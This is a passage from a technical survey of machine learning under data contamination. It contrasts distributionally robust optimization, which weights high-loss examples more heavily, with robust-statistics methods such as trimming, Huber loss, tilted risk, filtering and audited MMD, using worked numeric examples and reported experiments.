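This is lowest halfway between the two readings, at θ = 4.5. That estimate is further from the truth than the unprotected one, and at least 3.5 above every sound reading. If the faulty reading were 100, the estimate would be 49.5, while the ordinary mean would be 10. Without the faulty reading, the worst two would be −1 and 1, and the estimate would be 0.

| Method | Weight on the faulty reading | Estimate | Average loss on the sound readings |
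|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| CVaR, worst five readings | 20% | 1.56 | 2.8 |
| Chi-squared DRO, α = 0.5 | 37% | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| CVaR, worst two readings | 50% | 4.5 | 20.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO, α = 0.2 | 50% | 4.5 | 20.6 |

Chi-squared DRO with α = 0.5 does more damage than CVaR with the same α because its adversary can put more weight on a single reading. At α = 0.2, the adversary can put all the weight on one of ten readings, since that gives a divergence of 4.5 and the radius is 8. The learner then minimises the largest loss, which again leads it to an answer of 4.5.

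The adversary puts its weight on examples with high losses, and a contaminator who wants to move the estimate plants examples of that kind. If planted examples make up a share ε of the data and have the highest losses, they make up ε/α of the examples that CVaR counts. With 5% contamination, that share is 50% at α = 0.1 and 100% at α = 0.05.

The subgroup bound still holds, but lowering it no longer helps the sound data. Moving the estimate from 0 to 4.5 cuts the average loss on the worst two readings from 50.5 to 30.25, but raises the average loss on the worst two sound readings from 1 to 28.1.

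The absolute loss kept the estimate at 0.1 under the order-1 Wasserstein adversary, but it gives no such protection here. As θ moves from −1 towards 10, its distance from 10 shrinks exactly as fast as its distance from −1 grows. Every estimate from 0 to 4.7 therefore has the same average loss on its worst two readings, so minimising that loss does not favour 0.

Whether 4.5 is a mistake depends on where the 10 came from. Duchi and Namkoong analyse data from several populations with different means. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR estimate under squared loss approaches the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the population means, however rare some of the populations are. For populations centred on 0 and 10, that centre is 5. This is the right behaviour if the 10 came from a real flood. For faulty data, the method in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives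 for Noisy Labels* minimises over the divergence ball instead of maximising.

### The COMPAS experiment

Zhai and colleagues looked for the same effect in COMPAS, a set of court records used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. They used ordinary training, CVaR and chi-squared DRO to fit a small neural network to 5,049 examples. They then measured the average test accuracy and the lowest accuracy among four overlapping groups (white, non-white, male and female).

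On the original data, both DRO methods did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Choosing the best model from each run with the help of group labels, Zhai and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| CVaR | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9% | 67.3% |

The gaps are small, but the accuracy of the DRO models also jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily all the while, so Zhai and colleagues ruled out a failure of optimisation and suspected outliers. They tested this in two steps:

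1. They trained a network in the ordinary way, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and started again with a new network. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 examples, and 4,049 remained. On these data, both DRO methods became stable and did better than ordinary training.
2. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

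The removal step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule selects examples by loss and DRO also assigns weight by loss. The rule would have removed the examples that cause problems for DRO even if they were correct. Ordinary training mispredicts about three people in ten, so the 1,000 removed examples could all be correct records of people who did something unlikely. Some may also belong to the poorly served groups that DRO should protect. The thesis acknowledges that the removed examples are "not 100% outliers" and relies on the label flips to address this problem.

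The flips are better evidence because Zhai and colleagues chose them at random and knew which labels were wrong. The flips show that wrong labels can cause the instability, but not how many of the 1,000 removed examples were errors. The cleaned data were unusually easy to predict, so a flipped label probably stood out more than it would have in the original records.

A calculation may explain why accuracy jumped while the loss fell smoothly. Take the cat pictures of which 30% are labelled "dog", and let p be the model's predicted probability of "cat". Cross-entropy alone gave p = 0.7. CVaR at α = 0.2 counts only the fifth of the pictures with the highest loss, and these are all labelled "dog" when p is above 0.5 and all labelled "cat" when it is below. The p that minimises the loss is therefore 0.5, where a tiny change in the model can reverse the classification of every picture. The same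 happens if the labels are right but the outcome is unpredictable, as reoffending often is.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) reports a similar weakness in a milder form of DRO, which gives high losses extra weight without optimising for the worst case. When outliers replaced 5% of the observations in a linear regression, the method did worse than least squares. Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm called DORO that sets aside the very highest losses before applying DRO.

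### When the worst-case classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise a separate objection, which applies even to clean data. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which counts a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. With only two possible losses, the adversary can do nothing except move weight from correct answers to mistakes. For CVaR, the result is

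worst-case error = min(1, average error/α)

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. At α = 0.2, a classifier with 5% errors has a worst-case error of 25%, and one with 8% errors has 40%. The ordinary classifier with the fewest errors is therefore also the best in the worst case. Hu and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree for any f-divergence, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

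Training uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues add two results for that case. One is that DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. This result assumes unlimited data, a completely flexible model, a differentiable f (which excludes CVaR) and a loss from a class that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses.

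The other result covers finite data and restricted models with a single output. Any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope times a factor that never falls as the loss rises. The KL adversary, for instance, weights an example with loss ℓ in proportion to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. Tilted losses use the same exponential weights. If γ = 1, these weights turn the logistic loss into the exponential loss of AdaBoost. For a mislabelled example with a margin of −5, the slope has size 0.99 under the logistic loss and 148 under the exponential loss.

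Hu and colleagues conclude that this kind of DRO does more harm than good in classification, because the steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers and does not in general make its error rate robust to shift. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, DRO can make the model robust to shift, but it still makes it more sensitive to outliers.

Their remedy is to give the adversary less freedom. The designer sorts the examples into groups, by class or by time and place of collection, and the adversary may reweight whole groups only. With a divergence similar to chi-squared and a small enough limit δ, the objective becomes

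R + √δ × (standard deviation of the group risks)

where R is the average risk. The model must now do about equally well on every group. Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers with a KL limit of 0.5, treating each class as a group. The table gives four of their eight data sets, with the ordinary error first and the error under the worst permitted mix of classes second.

| Data | Ordinary training | Free reweighting | Group reweighting |
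|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Letters | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0% / 14.4% | 11.5% / 15.9% | 12.7% / 13.8% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

Free reweighting had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight data sets. Group reweighting had the lowest error under the worst mix on seven of them, and on the satellite images it matched ordinary training.

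Reweighting groups instead of individual examples reduces an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose one instrument produced the readings −1, −0.4, 0.4, 1 and 10, and another produced the other five. If the adversary can put all the weight on either instrument, it chooses the faulty one, and the estimate is that group's mean, 2.0. This is better than 4.5 but still twice as far from the truth as the ordinary mean. Someone contaminating the data could do more damage by planting examples in a small group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) develops an algorithm with guarantees for group reweighting when labels can be arbitrary, but only for a model with a single neuron.

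### Ways around the objection

Hu and colleagues' result is about the worst reweighting of individual mistakes, so it does not rule out gains for particular groups. Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 53.9% to 66.4% on a large set of celebrity photographs, although average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* avoids the objection by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and no two make the same mistake. Each one alone has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of the examples are all mistakes. Choosing among the five at random gives each example at most a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR error falls to 20% while the average accuracy stays at 90%.

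*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) instead lets the adversary choose subpopulations by their inputs alone. If the cat pictures all look alike, this adversary cannot single out those labelled "dog", and the best p returns to 0.7. But the learner must then estimate the average loss for each input, which it cannot do by simple averaging when every input appears only once.

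In very large models, reweighting may make no difference at all. *Contextures* considers a linear model with more parameters than examples, squared loss and gradient descent in small steps. If every example's weight settles at some positive value, training ends at the same exact fit as ordinary training from the same starting point, whatever the weights. A similar result holds for very wide neural networks. To change the outcome, the designer has to stop training early, alter the training set, or penalise the parameters so heavily that the model no longer fits the data closely. (CVaR can give examples zero weight, so the theorem does not always cover it.)

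### Newer evidence and language models

In contrast to the COMPAS result, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that random label noise does not always defeat high-loss weighting in deep networks. The paper's method trains several networks that give extra weight to high-loss examples. With 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels flipped at random, it still beat both a version that gave extra weight to random examples and baselines without DRO, on clean test sets from outside the training distribution. The paper attributes this to wrong labels producing losses that vary erratically from one pass to the next, whereas examples from under-represented groups have consistently high losses. That is plausible while a network is memorising its labels, but it cannot hold for a model too simple to memorise them, such as the single estimate in the example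 of the ten readings.

DRO is also used in language-model training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to a prompt, where an annotator has preferred one response to the other. Its logistic loss depends on a margin that measures how far the model has moved, relative to a fixed reference model, towards the preferred response and away from the other. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) minimises the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein or KL ambiguity set, to prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) does the same for a squared loss on differences in reward, in training that continues as the model produces new responses.

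*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the adversary in robust DPO as concentrating on pairs with a high loss. Suppose annotators have reversed one pair in ten by mistake, and the model has learned a margin of 2 in favour of the better response on every pair. The reversed pairs then have a margin of −2. At γ = 1, the KL adversary gives each of them 7.4 times the weight of a sound pair, so a tenth of the data gets 45% of the weight. A pair with the same margin from a minority of users with different tastes would get the same extra weight, and we can't tell the two apart from the loss alone.

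Some newer methods give the adversary more structure. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group reweighting to training reasoning models. *TPO* (2026) combines groups of preference data with Wasserstein limits, and treats a shift in preferences as a change in the probability of each label. For a given pair of responses, its worst case adds a penalty on the margin. This prepares the model for labels that may reverse later, but not for labels that are already wrong.

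## Discounting suspect examples, the method of robust statistics

A learner that gives extra weight to high-loss examples also gives extra weight to any outliers in the training set. Robust statistics instead treats badly fitting examples as probable errors and reduces their influence. The term "distributional robustness" can mislead because readers now associate it with DRO. Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that deal with outliers, as Kuhn and colleagues recount.

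### Searching for the best correction

Because contamination happens before the learner chooses its model, the learner can try to undo the damage. Let R, which Blanchet and colleagues call the rectification set, contain the distributions that the data might plausibly have come from before the corruption. The learner solves the min-min problem

minimise over θ: min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

The rectification set can contain exactly the same distributions as an ambiguity set in DRO, but here the learner picks the member with the lowest loss.

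Jiang and Xie, in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, show how familiar estimators arise from this form. Suppose R contains every reweighting of n examples in which no example has a weight above 1/k. The learner minimises the weighted loss by putting weight 1/k on each of the k examples that fit best and none on the others. With squared loss, this is least trimmed squares, a regression method that ignores a fixed number of the worst-fitting examples. If an adversary chose the weights from the same set, the result would be CVaR.

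In the earlier example of ten readings, nine are sound and centred on 0, and the tenth is a faulty 10. If the learner can drop one reading, it gets the lowest total squared loss by dropping the 10, and its estimate is 0. CVaR over the worst two readings gave an estimate of 4.5.

The designer has to decide how many examples to drop, and dropping too few can do more harm than dropping too many. If there were two faulty readings of 10 and the learner dropped only one, the estimate would return to 1.0. If both were 100, it would be 10. Dropping two readings from the original ten does little harm, because the learner discards the 10 and either −1 or 1, which gives an estimate of 0.125 or −0.125.

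Other estimators correct the data in other ways. Winsorised regression keeps every example but replaces the largest squared residuals with the largest one the designer accepts as genuine. The Huber-skip estimator caps each squared residual at a fixed value H. Jiang and Xie obtain the median by letting the learner choose positive weights ωᵢ for the squared errors, subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². For a given θ, the weights that minimise the loss are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|, and the weighted loss is then the square of the average distance. The median is the θ that minimises this average.

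Huber's best-known estimator, from 1964, uses a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

½(θ − x)² if |θ − x| < k, and k|θ − x| − ½k² otherwise

Huber's loss also results from a correction. Suppose the learner can move a reading from x to any point z, with a penalty of k per unit of distance, and chooses z to minimise ½(θ − z)² + k|z − x|. A reading within k of θ stays where it is. A more distant one moves towards θ until it is exactly k away, and the total is then Huber's linear formula. Wasserstein DRO of order 1, discussed earlier, also has a fixed penalty per unit of distance, but there the adversary moves readings away from the estimate.

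| Estimator | Correction the learner may make | Estimate from the ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| Least trimmed squares | Drop one reading | 0 |
| Winsorised mean | Lower the largest squared error to the second largest | 0 |
| Huber-skip, H = 4 | Cap every squared error at 4 | 0 |
| Median | Weight readings by inverse distance | 0.1 |
| Huber loss, k = 1 | Move readings at a price of 1 per unit | 0.13 |

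All five estimates would stay the same if the faulty reading were 100.

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the transport cost so that the learner moves only the outliers. The new cost is concave, so each further unit of distance adds less to it than the one before. Suppose the cost of moving a reading a distance D is √D and the loss is the absolute error. At an estimate of 0, moving the faulty reading from 10 to 0 reduces the loss by 10 at a cost of 3.2, while moving the reading at 1 to 0 reduces the loss by 1 at a cost of 1. The learner therefore uses its budget on the outlier first, and a budget just large enough to move it gives an estimate of 0. With a cost of D², a small first step has almost no cost for any reading, so the learner pulls all the readings together, both sound and faulty. In a simulated regression, the line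 fitted with this convex cost was wrong whatever the budget.

They also fitted volatility surfaces, which describe how the volatility implied by option prices varies between contracts. Their surfaces were 30.4% smoother than those from baseline methods, and the average percentage error was 6.3% lower. According to financial theory, the surfaces should be smooth, so the added smoothness suggests that the method removed outliers. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knew which prices were wrong.

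### Why the best case is harder to compute

DRO keeps a convex problem convex because the maximum of several convex functions is convex, but the minimum usually is not, as Jiang and Xie (2024) point out in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*. For the ten readings, with squared errors capped at 4, this lack of convexity allows a local minimum at θ = 10, where the total loss is 36, compared with 7.12 at θ = 0. Near 10, all nine sound readings have reached the cap, so small changes in θ affect only the loss on the faulty reading. A learner that starts there and takes small steps will stay there, treating the nine sound readings as the outliers.

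Starting from the ordinary fit does not always help. Suppose nine points at x = 1 or x = −1 satisfy y = 2x, and a faulty tenth lies at x = 10, y = 0. The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 0.17. It misses the faulty point by 1.65 and every sound point by 1.83. A simple trimming algorithm that drops the worst-fitting point and refits will therefore drop a sound point, and after the refit a sound point will again fit worst. The algorithm never finds the best trimmed fit, which has a slope of 2 and zero loss.

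### Tilted risk

Trimming either keeps an example or drops it. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, adjust the weights smoothly, with a single number t that the designer chooses:

R_t(θ) = (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ exp(tℓ(θ, xᵢ))]

As t approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average loss. For nonzero t, its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with example i weighted in proportion to exp(tℓ(θ, xᵢ)). A positive t therefore gives more weight to examples with high losses, and a negative t gives more weight to examples with low losses.

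At an estimate of 0, the squared loss is 100 for the faulty reading and 0 for the reading at 0. Setting t = 0.1 gives the faulty reading e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the reading at 0. Setting t = −0.1 gives it e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times the weight of the reading at 0. The estimate that minimises the tilted risk is about 4.0 for t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for t = −0.1.

The sign of t decides who chooses the weights. If Q is a reweighting of the training sample P̂, a standard identity gives

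R_t = max over Q of {E_Q[ℓ] − KL(Q, P̂)/t} for t > 0

R_t = min over Q of {E_Q[ℓ] + KL(Q, P̂)/|t|} for t < 0

The first line is KL DRO with a penalty on the KL divergence instead of a limit, and the second is its min-min counterpart. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) also connects the tilted risk to CVaR, and uses positive tilts to treat subgroups more fairly and negative tilts to limit the effect of outliers.

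The strength of a negative tilt has to match the scale of the losses, because the tilt suppresses an example only if its loss exceeds the typical loss by much more than 1/|t|. With t = −0.01, the faulty reading keeps about 37% of the weight of a sound one, and the estimate is 0.43. A strong negative tilt has the same weakness as a cap. With t = −0.1, the objective has a second local minimum just below 10.

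Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, study negative tilts for losses with no upper limit. If the mean square of the loss is bounded, the gap between the tilted risk on n examples and the true risk shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. They also give guarantees for training data with noisy outliers. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, adapt tilting to data that arrive one example at a time, using the same amount of computation per example as ordinary training. In their experiments, negative tilts suppressed outliers in regression, and positive tilts found more members of a rare class with little loss of precision.

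### Filtering in many dimensions

A single reading of 10 among readings near 0 is easy to spot, but when each example has thousands of coordinates, outliers can do great damage without looking unusual.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error that grows with the number of coordinates d. If 10% contamination on one side shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations in each of 10,000 coordinates, the combined error is 0.14 × √10,000, or 14. Tukey's median is the deepest point in the data, where a point's depth is the fewest examples that any flat cut through it leaves on one side. For normal data, its error does not grow with d, apart from sampling error, but computing it in high dimensions is NP-hard.

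Discarding the most distant examples fails for another reason. An uncorrupted example with 10,000 independent coordinates, each of variance 1, typically lies about 100 units from the mean. An adversary can place a tenth of the data 100 units from the mean, all in the same direction. None of these examples is unusually far from the mean, but together they move it by 10 units.

They do leave a trace, because the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 900. Filtering looks for this trace. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues developed it, and Blanchet and colleagues credit that work with the first efficient estimator for normal data whose error does not depend on the dimension. Suppose that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction. One version of the filter repeats four steps:

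1. Compute the mean μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the examples that remain.
2. Find the direction v in which they vary most.
3. If the variance along v is no more than a fixed multiple of σ², stop and return μ̂.
4. Otherwise give each example the score (v·(xᵢ − μ̂))², and remove it with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.

The ten readings have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 9.3, while the variance of the nine sound readings alone is 0.35. The faulty reading has a score of 81, and the scores of the sound ones add up to 12.1. The filter always removes the faulty reading, and it removes 0.15 sound readings on average. More generally, when ε is small and the variance is far above σ², the outliers account for most of the total score, so each round removes more bad examples than good ones in expectation. Each round also removes the example with the highest score,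 so the procedure must end.

The outliers that survive cannot do much harm. Suppose a share ε of the remaining examples is bad and moves the mean by Δ in some direction. Those examples must lie Δ/ε away on average, so they add at least about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. The filter has stopped, so this is at most a constant times σ², and therefore

Δ ≤ constant × σ√ε

By the same argument, the filter's mistaken removal of sound examples has a limited effect. Given enough data, the total error is of order σ√ε in any number of dimensions.

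No method can improve on that order if the only assumption is a limit on the variance. Consider a data set in which nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are 3.16. The values may all be clean, with a mean of 0.316 and a variance of 0.9, or the 3.16s may be contamination and the clean data may have a mean of 0. The data set is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the mean is wrong by at least 0.158 in one of them. For general σ and ε, the outlying value is σ/√ε and the error in one of the cases is at least σ√ε/2.

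Stronger assumptions about the clean data allow a smaller error. Blanchet and colleagues define a data set as (ε, δ)-stable if removing any fraction ε of it changes the mean by at most δ and leaves the variance in every direction within δ²/ε of 1. Filtering a contaminated version of such a set gives an error of order δ. If the clean data are only assumed to have bounded variance, δ is of order √ε. For normal data, δ is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), because a normal distribution has so few extreme values that removing them changes little. At ε = 0.01, the two values of δ are 0.1 and 0.02, ignoring constants.

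Diakonikolas and colleagues also described a version that weights examples instead of removing them. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), the same cap as in trimming, but the weighted covariance must also be close to the clean distribution's.

### From means to models

An example affects a trained model only through its gradient, the direction in which it pulls the parameters. Sever, a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, therefore applies the filter to gradients. It trains a model normally, computes the gradient of the loss on each example at the fitted parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes examples with high scores in that direction and retrains, repeating until the filter removes nothing more.

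The line with the faulty point at x = 10 shows why gradients are more informative than losses. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the slope is −2x times the residual. At the fitted slope of 0.17, this gradient is 33 for the faulty point and −3.7 for each sound one. The faulty point has the smallest loss of any point, but its score is 81 times that of any other, so Sever removes it and recovers the slope of 2. In the earlier example, the faulty point at (0, 100) has a very large loss but a gradient of zero. Sever can leave it in because it doesn't affect the slope.

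Sever's guarantee follows from the one for robust mean estimation. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds parameters at which the average clean gradient has length of order σ√ε. These parameters are close to the best ones if the loss is strongly convex, but for a neural network they may only be close to a stationary point, which is not necessarily a good one.

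Median-of-means limits the influence of outliers without identifying them. The learner divides the data at random into K blocks, computes the mean of each block and takes the median of those means. One random division of the ten readings into pairs gives

(−1, 0.4), (−0.6, 1), (−0.4, 10), (−0.2, 0), (0.2, 0.6)

The means are −0.3, 0.2, 4.8, −0.1 and 0.4, and their median is 0.2. The faulty reading distorts only one block's mean, so the median stays among the other four. The method works as long as more than half the blocks contain no outlier, so K must be more than twice the number of outliers. With a share ε of outliers, each block can then have at most about 1/(2ε) examples, and its mean has a standard deviation of about σ√(2ε). Filtering gives the same order of error.

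Guillaume Lecué and Matthieu Lerasle extended the idea to learning in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). To compare two models f and g, they compute the average difference in loss within each block and take the median over the blocks. The learner chooses the f that does best against its strongest rival:

minimise over f: max over g of median over blocks of (average loss of f − average loss of g)

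This is a minimax problem in which the opponent chooses a competing model but cannot alter the data. In practice, each gradient step uses the block that currently supplies the median, so a block with an extreme outlier seldom influences training.

### What makes an outlier recognisable

Many robust estimators can be derived from the min-min form, but that doesn't prove that they work. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the form is "antithetical to a robust formulation" in the usual sense. DRO guarantees that if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the true loss is no higher than the worst-case loss. The lowest loss over a set of corrections gives no such guarantee, and a very optimistic learner could correct away everything that its model fails to explain. According to Chan and colleagues, advocates of the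 min-min form defend it only indirectly, by noting that it reproduces procedures already known to be robust.

They ask instead why DRO goes wrong. The obvious suspicion is that its ambiguity set is too large. But Chan and colleagues prove that one such set, which allows for both sampling error and a share α of corrupted data, is the smallest that contains the clean distribution with a given level of confidence. Even this set allows the adversary to move a share α of the mass anywhere. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

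(1 − α) × (average loss) + α × (highest possible loss)

which is infinite for squared loss on unbounded data.

They explain that DRO usually assumes nothing about the clean distribution. If the clean distribution could be anything, it could produce a 10 every tenth time, and nothing in the data would distinguish a planted outlier from a genuine example. A learner can recognise outliers only if it assumes that the clean distribution would not produce them.

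Suppose we know that clean readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that at most a tenth of the distribution has been replaced. The median of the corrupted distribution then lies between the 40% and 60% quantiles of the clean one, so it is within 0.15 of the clean mean. If a very large sample has a median of 0.1, the clean mean is between −0.05 and 0.25, whether the outliers are at 10 or at 10 million. The learner can now safely minimise the worst expected loss over these means, which with squared loss gives the midpoint, 0.1. Once the ambiguity set excludes implausible distributions, the minimax method no longer gives the outlier special weight.

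Chan and colleagues prove a more general result for families of distributions that differ only in location and have a single, well-behaved peak, such as the normal. The range of locations in their set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's estimator, and can be narrower. Huber's estimator also had a worst-case justification from the start. Huber showed that, for normal data with symmetric contamination, the right k gives the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples among estimators that shift with the data.

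The min-min form can have a guarantee too, if its corrections obey similar restrictions. In their survey, Blanchet and colleagues draw on a theorem of Zhu and colleagues for clean data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The rectification set contains only distributions that are close to the sample in total variation and whose mean changes little when a small share of their mass is removed. Minimising squared loss over both θ and this set gives an error of order

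σ[ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n)]

with high probability, and no method can improve on this dependence on ε, d and n. The restriction on the set does the work that Chan and colleagues attribute to structure. Filtering uses structure as well, through the limit σ² on the variance.

The guarantees hold only if these assumptions are true. River levels do not follow a normal distribution, and a learner that assumes they do will discard readings from a real flood, or a rare but valid group of examples, along with faulty readings.

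### Checking a small sample instead

Some contamination produces no outliers. False diagnoses in medical records, for example, may look much like correct ones. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) replaces assumptions about the clean distribution with an audit. Its method, contamination-corrected maximum mean discrepancy (CC-MMD), starts from a pool of N examples that follows Huber's model. A classifier or other automatic system gives each example a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be genuine. Experts then audit m examples drawn at random, recording 1 for genuine and 0 for contaminated.

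The scores may be poor, so the method uses the audit to correct their total. It computes each audited example's residual, which is the true value minus the score, then multiplies the sum of the residuals by N/m and adds the result to the total. Suppose 10,000 examples have scores that add up to 6,000, and the residuals of 1,000 audited examples add up to −200. The corrected number of genuine examples is 6,000 − 10 × 200 = 4,000. On average over random audits, the corrected number equals the true number however bad the scores are, but bad scores make it vary more from one audit to another.

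Gligić and Farahi correct the terms of the maximum mean discrepancy in the same way. This is a distance between two distributions, based on a function k that measures how similar two examples are:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ come from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other. Training makes the model's output resemble the genuine part of the pool by this measure. The corrected sums are unbiased, but the estimate is a ratio of sums, so it is only approximately unbiased. Its error relative to a full check of the pool shrinks as 1/√m.

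In a simulated regression with clusters of outliers, Gligić and Farahi compared CC-MMD with Huber's loss and with Tukey's biweight, a loss that becomes constant for large errors. The table gives averages over 200 data sets, and the last column is the distance between the fitted and true parameter pairs.

| Method | Intercept (true value 1) | Slope (true value 2) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
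| Huber loss | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.89 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| MMD, uncorrected | 0.97 | 2.15 | 0.26 |
| MMD, audited examples only | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| CC-MMD | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

The scores in this test were weak, with a genuine example scoring higher than a contaminated one only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The fairest comparison is with the fifth row, which uses the same audit but discards the unaudited data. Keeping that data reduced the error by a further 35%.

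A test on concrete came closer to contamination without outliers. The task was to predict the strength of concrete that had cured for 28 days, and the contaminated examples were samples that had cured for at most 7 days. Gligić and Farahi removed the curing time from the inputs, so the young samples looked like ordinary but weaker concrete. They audited 20% of the training data. With 60% contamination, the test error was 0.58 for CC-MMD, 0.76 for squared loss, 0.77 for Huber's loss and 0.95 for Tukey's biweight. The robust losses did not help because the bad examples did not have unusually large residuals. Whenever contamination exceeded 10%, CC-MMD was the best of the methods that trained on the whole pool, but this ranking leaves out training on the audited examples alone.

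Contamination of 60% would defeat any method that relies on sound examples being in the majority. An audit has no such limit in principle, and Gligić and Farahi tested higher rates with a model that generates handwritten digits. They audited 1,000 images from a pool of 10,000, in which the contaminants were characters from other scripts. At 80% contamination, the squared discrepancy from clean digits was 0.0037 with CC-MMD and 0.046 with the uncorrected measure. A model trained with full knowledge of which images were digits reached 0.00055. Up to 50% contamination, CC-MMD also beat training on the audited images alone. Above that rate, the unaudited images contained too few digits to give a clear advantage.

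The method depends on a random and error-free audit. An audit that covers only easy cases, or experts who make the same mistakes as the classifier, would bias the correction. Gligić and Farahi have not systematically tested the method on high-dimensional data or deliberate attacks. The exact calculation also compares every pair of examples, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the pool's size.

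## Handling outliers and distribution shift together

A training set can contain errors and also have too few examples of some group that the model will encounter in use. Both the errors and the examples from a poorly served group have high losses. Protecting rare groups means giving high-loss examples more weight, while guarding against outliers means giving them less.

The number of examples set aside as outliers can be close to the size of the smallest group. CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs on which CVaR helped the worst-off group, has 162,770 training pictures. Zhai and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in them and checked the accuracy on 16 overlapping groups. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 pictures, or 0.85% of the data. Their method, DORO, set aside the 0.5% or 1% of examples with the highest losses. Since 1% is 1,628 pictures, DORO could in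 principle have set aside every picture of a blond man.

### Trimming before reweighting

DORO combines a min-min method with a minimax one. Let P̄ be the contaminated distribution. The learner looks for a distribution P′ that could be the clean one under Huber's model, meaning that P̄ = (1 − ε)P′ + εH for some H. The adversary then reweights P′ within the usual limits:

minimise over θ and P′: max over Q near P′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)]

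For a given θ, the best P′ leaves out the share ε of the data with the highest losses. The algorithm does this separately on each small batch of training examples:

1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch and sort the losses.
2. Set aside the share ε with the highest losses.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold η that minimises the dual formula for CVaR or chi-squared DRO.
4. Keep η fixed and adjust θ by one gradient step to lower the result.

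For a batch of 400 pictures with ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, the algorithm sets aside two pictures and lowers the loss on the worst 80 or so of the other 398. A picture that it sets aside in one pass can still count in the next.

In the earlier example, nine of the ten readings are sound and centred on 0, and the other is a faulty 10. The learner now sets aside one reading and minimises the average squared loss over the worst two of the remaining nine. At θ = 0 it sets aside the 10, and the worst two are −1 and 1. Their average loss is 1, which is the objective's minimum, so the best estimate is 0, compared with 4.5 for CVaR without trimming.

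The objective also has a local minimum at 4.7. When θ is above 4.5, −1 is further away than 10, so the learner sets aside −1. The two remaining readings with the highest loss are then 10 and −0.6. Their midpoint is 4.7, where their average loss is 28.1. A learner that starts at the ordinary mean of 1.0 and takes small steps will reach 0, but one that starts anywhere above 4.5 will end at 4.7. Starting from a model already trained with CVaR is therefore risky, because its estimate is 4.5, exactly on the boundary.

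### What trimming can guarantee

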